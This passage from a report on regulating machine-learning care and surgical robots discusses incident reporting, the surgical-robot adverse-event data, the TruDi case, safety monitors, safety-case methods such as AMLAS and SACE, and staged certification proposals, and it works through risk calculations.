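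A short period of use can add to the evidence from such tests. Suppose the tests make an assessor 90% confident that a new version is as safe as the old one, which breaks one hip per million transfers. If the only other possibility is that the new version is ten times as dangerous, 83,000 transfers without a fracture raise that confidence to 95%. The fleet makes that many in about ten days. If the other possibility is that it is only twice as dangerous, reaching 95% takes 747,000 transfers without a fracture, or three months, and the next update would arrive first. Field use can therefore reveal a very bad update fairly quickly, but gradual decline is easier to find by comparing each version with the original on the same test data.

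Eide and Holt propose a more cautious rule. After recertification, earlier observations no longer count towards the robot's authorised limits, but every confirmed failure that led to the recertification must become a compulsory test. Retesting a known failure takes little work, so this part is easy to support. Discarding the whole good record every month is harder to justify. It could discourage a maker from correcting a model that often misses black straps, because the corrected robot would have less evidence to support it than the faulty one.

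A robot may also need a new decision when its maker has changed nothing. If a supplier changes the colour of the slings, a frozen model can start making more mistakes, but the rules on modified products don't apply because the robot is the same. Eide and Holt would require makers to recertify the robot, or revise the conditions in which it may work, once its surroundings differ too much from those in the original tests. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft from a group of surgeons, complain that regulators give too little guidance on detecting such drift. In practice, the maker often has to learn about the drift from incident reports.

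### From an incident to the risk file

An incident report is most useful if the maker can tell from it which part of the risk estimate was wrong. Suppose the fleet has 292 slips in a year, as predicted, but nine broken hips instead of three. Then *P1* was right and *P2* was about three times too low. The maker should look at the padding and the lift height before retraining the grip model.

In the United States, hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must normally inform the FDA within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again.

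Under the MDR's reporting system, called vigilance, a manufacturer must report a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15. The duty also covers class I devices, so if a transfer robot that no notified body has examined broke someone's hip, its manufacturer would still have to report it. A slip that harms nobody may also count as serious if it could have caused a serious injury.

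Article 88 of the MDR adds trend reporting for less serious incidents and expected side effects. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. It must choose the statistical method and the observation period beforehand, in its plan for monitoring the device after sale.

Trend reporting suits monthly updates well. Suppose the robot's slips are minor enough to fall under Article 88. The expected number for the fleet is about 24 a month, and 37 or more would occur by chance in only 1 month in 100. If an update doubled the slip rate, there would be a 96% chance of at least 37 slips in the first month. The maker would learn very little from broken hips in the same time, because the chance of seeing at least one would rise only from 22% to 39%.

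The calculation assumes that the maker hears about every slip. Carers may not report a slip that ended safely on the mattress. The robot could keep its own record, but that record would omit any slip its model failed to detect.

Machinery law has no comparable vigilance system for delivery robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" every five years, starting in July 2025. The data cover machines that need special assessment and others that a member state is concerned about. The Commission uses the data to help decide which kinds of machine should need outside review, and repeated serious accidents linked to residual risks are one ground for adding a category. A member state can raise a concern sooner. But none of this ensures that a manufacturer in one country learns of an accident with a similar robot in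 another. The incident-reporting rules due in machinery law by August 2028 will cover only high-risk AI.

### Fourteen years of reports on robotic surgery

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) wrote software to search the free text of these reports and checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 events involving surgical robots between 2000 and 2013.

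| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other or unknown | 1,028 | 9.7% |

Surgeons controlled these robots throughout, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomous ones. But some of the malfunctions would matter for any care robot. In 1,078 events, instruments moved or switched on by themselves, did not work, or were not recognised by the system. Reporters linked 52 injuries and two deaths to these problems. Another 536 events were system errors, in which the robot's safety mechanisms detected a fault. In 62% of those, the team had to finish the operation without the robot, so people still had to look after the patient after a safe stop.

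Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period, so the number of reports equals about 0.6% of procedures. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat such figures as lower bounds. The malfunction rate was 0.46% of procedures in the reports but averaged 3% at hospitals that published their own experience, more than six times as high. A manufacturer that took its *P1* from the database could therefore underestimate it by a similar factor.

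The number of reports can also rise without the robots becoming more dangerous. Between 2006 and 2013, annual reports increased about 32-fold while procedures increased tenfold. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the safety of robotic surgery received publicity in 2013, which may explain part of the difference. Reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at 83 per 100,000 procedures. The same effect could mislead a transfer robot's maker. If nursing homes reported one slip in six before a newspaper story and one in two afterwards, reports would triple even if the number of slips stayed the same, and the maker might blame whichever model it had just installed.

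Many reports do not establish the cause either. Reporters attributed half of the 86 deaths up to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to staff mistakes, and gave no cause for nearly a third. Malfunctions were involved in 62% of the injuries. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had nine times as many reported deaths per procedure as gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues think this may reflect more difficult operations and less experience with robots. A care home that took only the frailest residents could similarly look dangerous because of their frailty.

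### TruDi before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The surgeon makes every movement, so the system is not a robot, but its history illustrates how hard it is to judge an update from incident reports. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on sale.

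According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

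Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the device or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may describe the same incident twice and can't establish blame on their own.

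Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but Reuters does not give the number of operations, which could change the conclusion. If the risk per operation had stayed the same and surgeons had used TruDi equally often in all seven years, the chance of a split at least as uneven as one injury before the update and ten after it would be about 1 in 50. If they had used it five times as often after the update, the chance would be more than half. The reports are a good reason to investigate the software, but they do not show that adding AI made the device more dangerous.

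Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence than reports, because a company or the FDA has usually identified a specific fault. Reuters cites researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices the FDA authorised under similar rules. This suggests that the first year after a decision needs closer attention, though neither recall counts nor report counts measure the injury rate.

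In its guidance on PCCPs, the FDA asks how makers will track adverse events for different updates. A maker of transfer robots could supply the missing denominator by having each robot record every lift and the version of its model. The maker could then divide the injuries under each version by the number of lifts under that version. Maestro already has some of the necessary equipment, since the clearance that included its PCCP also allowed the robot to send event logs to the cloud over 5G or Wi-Fi.

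## Independent safety monitors, safety cases and limits on use

Nobody can yet reliably predict how often a learned controller will act dangerously. Engineers can rely less on such predictions by limiting the force and speed the controller can command. Other proposals concern how a manufacturer argues that its robot is safe, what it compares the robot with, and where the robot may work while there is still little evidence of its safety.

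### A simple monitor around a learned controller

A safety monitor is a conventional program, with its own sensors, that checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the hypothetical transfer robot's learned controller commands 200 newtons and the limit is 120, the monitor reduces the command to 120.

The reliability target then applies to the monitor, and engineers can calculate the monitor's hardware failure rate with the methods behind performance levels. Suppose the controller commands too much force once in 1,000 transfers and the monitor is out of order in 1 transfer in 10,000. If the two are independent, excessive force reaches a resident once in 10 million transfers, or about once every three and a half years across the fleet. Even if a bad update made the controller command too much force in every transfer, the rate could not exceed 1 in 10,000, an upper limit that does not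 depend on the model. The controller still has to be reasonably good, because that limit would allow 292 such events a year. For this one hazard, the monitor largely removes the need to assume a stable failure rate for the controller, but only if the monitor has its own force sensors and does not rely on the model's estimate of where the resident is.

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, describes this design as a safety cage. It warns that crude limits can leave a learned component doing little more than imitating the limiter. Fixed limits also suit moving machines badly, because an arm takes time to stop. Control engineers therefore use barrier functions, which define a set of states from which the machine can always remain safe. For an arm at distance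 *d* from a resident, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the permitted speed *v* is:

*v* ≤ √(2*ad*)

If *a* is 2 metres per second squared and the brakes act at once, the arm's permitted approach speed is 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 4 centimetres, 0.2 at 1 centimetre and zero at contact. This limit suits a delivery robot, which should never touch anyone, but a transfer robot has to take hold of people and needs a force limit once contact begins.

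A force limit is not enough to separate safe grips from unsafe ones. A force of 80 newtons supports a resident when applied under the thighs but injures her when applied to a broken shoulder, and she can slide out of a loose grip without the force exceeding any limit. Designers can sometimes make such a hazard measurable with a simple sensor. For example, the robot could lift the resident 5 centimetres, pause, and measure the load on each strap of the sling. If one strap carried almost nothing, the monitor would lower her onto the mattress. This check would miss a strap that holds at first and slides later.

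The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. TR 5469 gives switching off the power as one example of a backup action, but adds that a monitor for a moving system has to act while a safe state is still reachable. For the transfer robot, the safe action changes during the lift.

| Position of the resident | Best response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the bed | Lower her onto the mattress | Small |
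| Between bed and chair | Hold her with mechanical brakes and call a carer | She hangs there until someone comes |
| Just above the chair | Lower her slowly | She may fall if the chair has moved |

In their ARC-2 proposal, Eide and Holt sensibly separate withdrawing a robot's authority from stopping it physically. A nursing home could forbid a suspect robot from starting new lifts but let it finish the one in progress.

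A human supervisor can make matters worse by overriding a machine's correct response to a hazard. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not see black ice, wonders why the autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over. A carer might likewise override a robot that has paused because a strap is loose.

### Functional safety standards for AI

The maker may want to use a learned model to monitor hazards that simple sensors cannot detect. For example, a camera model could block the lift when the sling looks insecure. Established functional safety standards either do not cover this or forbid it. TR 5469 gives an example scheme for classifying both the use and the technology. The last column of the table below applies its usage levels to the transfer robot.

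| Level | Use of AI | Transfer robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | Camera model that blocks an unsafe lift |
| A2 | Inside such a system, without automatic decisions | Model that reports a failing force sensor |
| B1, B2 | Only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the function developed | Tool that helps engineers design the contact stop |
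| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Learned arm controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Speech model that greets the resident |

The arm controller belongs in level C because its mistakes determine how often the robot needs its contact stop, and TR 5469 gives a change in this demand rate as its example of an indirect effect. A maker that assigned the controller to level D because a monitor supervises it would overlook this effect.

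The technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available, and no adequate methods for class III were known when the report appeared. Parts of one system can fall into different classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. The scheme is stricter than the EU Machinery Regulation on continued learning in use. It allows such learning only at level D, so it would rule out an arm controller that keeps learning in the nursing home.

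The PFH is a failure rate that covers a camera's circuits but not the model's mistakes. To address this gap, TR 5469 suggests estimating the model's error rate statistically and including more of the rare, dangerous cases in the test data. The estimate is valid only if the test data resemble the data the robot encounters in use.

Evidence that the scheme works for care robots is lacking. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) offers an example from another industry, a model that helps operators understand how a gas leak will spread. Its designers placed the model at level D and left the emergency shutdown to an independent conventional system. That is a good choice when a gas sensor can trigger the shutdown, but care robots pose a harder problem because no equally simple sensor can recognise every badly seated resident.

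TR 5469 is a technical report, and a maker cannot certify a robot against it. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, the TS 22440 series, which will contain requirements. According to a proposal on the BSI website, existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, says Part 1 will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Part 3 will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the standard as one in October.

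### Safety cases for learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for writing a safety case for a learned component. The right-hand column applies these stages to the transfer robot's sling-checking model.

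| Stage | Sling-checking model |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide what the model must do for the robot to be safe, given any buckle switches and the carer's role |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn "detect an insecure sling" into measurable limits, such as missing at most 1 in 100 |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check images, including dim rooms and very thin residents |
| 4. Learning | Train and test the model, and record the reasons for its design |
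| 5. Verification | Check whether the trained model meets the requirements |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the robot and test it with the real camera and motors |

Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim. If verification shows that the model misses black straps, the team goes back to the data, or even to the requirements.

The second stage can make testing much easier. Suppose carers leave the sling insecure in 1 transfer in 1,000. If the model misses 1 in 100 of these, the robot makes one unsafe lift in 100,000 transfers, or about 29 a year across the fleet. Showing that rate directly would take 300,000 transfers without an unsafe lift, but the maker can show the model's miss rate with only 300 insecure slings, none missed, staged with a mannequin. The result is valid only if staged mistakes look like real ones and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is right.

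AMLAS helps most with a failure rate that changes with the room, because the maker has to describe the conditions of use and find data for them. It also requires the maker to consider carers who trust the machine too much. The team must itself supply the acceptable level of risk as an input to the first stage. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before sale, so it fits the sling checker better than a controller that learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, 2025) adapts it for trial-and-error learning and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that had to reach a target without a collision. AMLAS involves considerable paperwork, with 34 pieces of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which works through a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system.

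*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion method that covers the whole robot. Under this method, the maker defines where and how the robot will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, and sets out how the robot will stay safe in them. The maker then derives safety requirements, justifies the design, deals with possible failures, plans for operation outside the defined conditions, and verifies the result.

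The plan for operation outside the defined conditions is the most useful addition for a robot that uses machine learning. The maker must show that the robot can detect when it is leaving those conditions and has a strategy for minimising risk outside them. For example, if the transfer robot's camera image became too dark in mid-lift, the robot could finish the lift slowly using only its force sensors. This strategy helps only if the robot detects the darkness. SACE covers only work done before the robot enters service, so it does not replace monitoring after sale.

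York researchers have taken part in medical applications. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines the AI Clinician, a program that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis. The researchers used expert opinion and published research to define four clinical hazards, then identified scenarios in which the program's advice would be unsafe. Like the analysis of the mammography robot, this one started from harmful actions rather than broken components. Preston, Sujan and Habli describe another project, on an AI platform piloted in Copenhagen and applied to the Welsh Ambulance Service. Both systems are software, and it is easier for a doctor to refuse a program's advice than for a carer to catch a falling resident.

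Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a team trying to show that its robot is safe tends to look for favourable evidence and explain away the rest. Suppose the sling model misses 6 of 300 staged slings, all on residents in silk nightdresses. The team could collect more images of silk and retrain the model, or it could exclude silk nightdresses from the conditions of use and report no misses in 294 trials. The exclusion makes the safety case look stronger, but night staff are unlikely to check what each resident is wearing.

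Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. SACE marks the points where the maker must justify its confidence, such as the completeness of its hazard list. This answers the objection if somebody outside the team tries to refute the case. A class I transfer robot generally has no such reviewer before sale, so its maker would have to appoint one. For example, it could pay a second team to argue that the robot is unsafe and keep any unanswered objections in the file.

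### At least as safe as present care

SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Railway engineers have a fairly simple one called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new system may carry no more total risk than an equivalent system already in service. TR 5469 lists GAMAB and ALARP among the criteria that an argument for AI might have to satisfy. Britain's military aviation regulator accepts, in a notice on machine learning, that "Globally At Least Equivalent" targets may be appropriate (MAA, 2025).

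For a care robot, the comparison would be with carers using an ordinary hoist. Comparing injuries avoids some of the difficulty of listing every hazard in advance, because a count of broken hips includes those with causes nobody predicted.

The word "overall" in GAMAB allows one risk to rise if others fall enough. Suppose hoists cause 10 hip fractures and 200 skin tears per million lifts, while the robot causes 1 fracture and 400 tears. The robot prevents 9 fractures but causes 200 more tears, so it is better overall if one fracture is worse than about 22 tears. Most people would probably agree that it is, but GAMAB does not specify how to weigh fractures against tears, and residents with fragile skin would suffer most of the additional tears.

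The comparison also needs data on current care. If the hoist's fracture rate is 1 in 100,000 lifts, researchers would have to record about 3 million lifts to observe 30 fractures. That is a year's lifts in roughly 205 homes the size of the one with five robots. Even with 30 fractures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 in 100,000. A home might also use the robot only for its easiest lifts, which would make the robot look safer than it is.

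The main objection to GAMAB is that it accepts poor care as the standard. Suppose fractures per million lifts average 10 across all homes but range from 3 in the best-staffed to 30 in the worst. A robot that causes 8 fractures per million lifts would pass against the average but more than double the rate in the best-staffed homes. The maker could respond by comparing the robot with good homes or by requiring it to improve on current care. Hawkins and colleagues allow for an acceptance threshold above current performance. But a stricter comparison could also do harm if it kept the robot out of the homes where it would prevent the most injuries.

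In their SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that comparing an autonomous system directly with an equivalent ordinary one may not be an effective test, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from each. In the EU, GAMAB could serve only as a minimum, because device law also requires makers to reduce risk as far as possible.

### Certification for one task in one place

An average comparison is little help in judging whether a particular robot suits a particular home. Two 2026 proposals from Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems, would make a robot's permission to operate depend on the task and setting. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes three layers of checks. The first tests whether the AI model stays within physical safety limits, the second whether the complete robot has the abilities its work requires, and the third whether a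 given robot may do a given kind of task at a given site.

CRAB-H applies the second layer to healthcare. Eide and Holt's sample profile for moving a patient between bed and wheelchair includes limits on force and the following requirements.

| Ability | Requirement | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall detection | Notice an imbalance of more than 8° from the planned path and start supporting the patient within 150 milliseconds | 15 simulated events, none missed |
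| Distress | Pause within 500 milliseconds and detect at least 95% of test signals | 30 scenarios |
| Positioning | Finish within 50 millimetres and 5° of the target | 20 transfers |
| Consent | Obtain a signal before starting and at each new phase | 25 interactions |

A buyer could check these concrete requirements, which is an advantage over a general promise of safety. But the tests are far too small to show that failures are rare. Eide and Holt acknowledge that a robot that misses nearly one fall in five could still have missed none of the 15 simulated falls. They also allow almost one unnecessary interruption per 100 transfers from errors in force measurement. In the invented fleet, that could mean 29,000 interrupted transfers a year, some with a resident in mid-air.

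Assessing some abilities requires judgement, so CRAB-H requires independent evaluators to agree. It measures agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For safety-critical abilities, the lower end of kappa's 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.80. If evaluators can't agree on whether a robot preserves a patient's dignity, for example, the robot gets no certificate for that ability, and a carer must supervise that aspect of every transfer.

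The profile partly restores the assumption of a known population by specifying the patients and the room. It covers people who weigh 40 to 120 kilograms and requires 1.8 metres of clear space around the transfer. It excludes anyone who cannot consent, which would rule out many residents with dementia. It also excludes transfers with mechanical hoists, which might rule out the hypothetical robot with its sling.

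The third layer limits how much a robot may do alone. For physical assistance, ARC allows no more than supervised task autonomy, with a person watching live. A robot with a frozen model could in principle reach the second-highest autonomy level, but one that learns on site must stay a level lower. Experience in an institution does not count towards permission to work in a private home. These rules directly address the evidence that learned policies fail in unfamiliar rooms. Live supervision is weaker protection, because even an attentive carer may be unable to intervene in time.

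Both proposals are untested drafts, and neither replaces CE marking. Eide and Holt have not published the accident records they used to derive the abilities. CRAB-H describes its figures for agreement on dignity as hypothetical in one place and as pilot results in another, while ARC-2 calls the pilot hypothetical. A company that may profit from certification has an interest in its adoption, so somebody else should test the thresholds before a regulator relies on them.

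### Release in stages

A maker can also limit the harm from a wrong risk estimate by releasing the robot gradually. Suppose the transfer robot breaks a hip once in 10,000 transfers, a hundred times as often as its maker believes.

| Stage | Transfers | Upper limit on the fracture rate if none occurs | Fractures expected at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for three months | 7,300 | 1 in 2,400 | 0.7 |
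| 100 robots for a year | 292,000 | 1 in 97,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 robots for a year | 2.92 million | 1 in 970,000 | 292 |

The maker could notice the problem in less than a year. With 100 robots, a fracture would occur about every 12 days, and the maker could stop after the second or third. With 1,000 robots, about 12 fractures would occur in the 15 days that EU law allows for reporting most serious incidents.

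The first stage could easily miss the problem if the maker counted only fractures, since there is a 48% chance of seeing none. Counting slips works much better if the fracture rate is high because the robots slip too often. If one slip in 100 breaks a hip, the ten robots would have about 73 slips in three months, while the maker expected fewer than one. Counting slips would not help if the robots slipped no more often than expected but every slip broke a hip.

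ARC includes a staged scheme for a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot starts under supervision and moves up a level after at least 400 hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved minor injury, near miss or worse. It must also follow its prescribed fallback steps in at least 98% of exceptions. Eide and Holt describe these values as proposals, not tested optima. The limit permits one intervention in 400 hours, so a robot whose true intervention rate was twice the limit would still meet it about 41% of the time. The transfer robot would complete only 200 transfers in 400 hours, which is 25 days of use, and a record with no slips could rule out only a slip rate above 1.5%.

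Widening the limits on use also means the robot will handle new groups of people. A year of lifting residents who weigh 50 to 80 kilograms provides little evidence about lifting someone who weighs 110, so the maker should count transfers for the new group separately. In the United States, the maker may also need a new FDA submission unless an authorised change control plan covers the wider limits.

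The rules must also allow limits to tighten. Under ARC, a robot that no longer meets its conditions automatically drops a level. Any harm to a vulnerable person revokes its permission, which is probably too strict for a machine that handles frail people. If bruises were a hundred times as common as hip fractures, the fleet would cause about 292 bruises a year, and roughly a quarter of the robots would lose their permission. Carers who depended on the robot would have a strong reason not to report a bruise. A limit on the rate of minor injuries would preserve more of the injury reports, though the home would have to accept some bruises openly.
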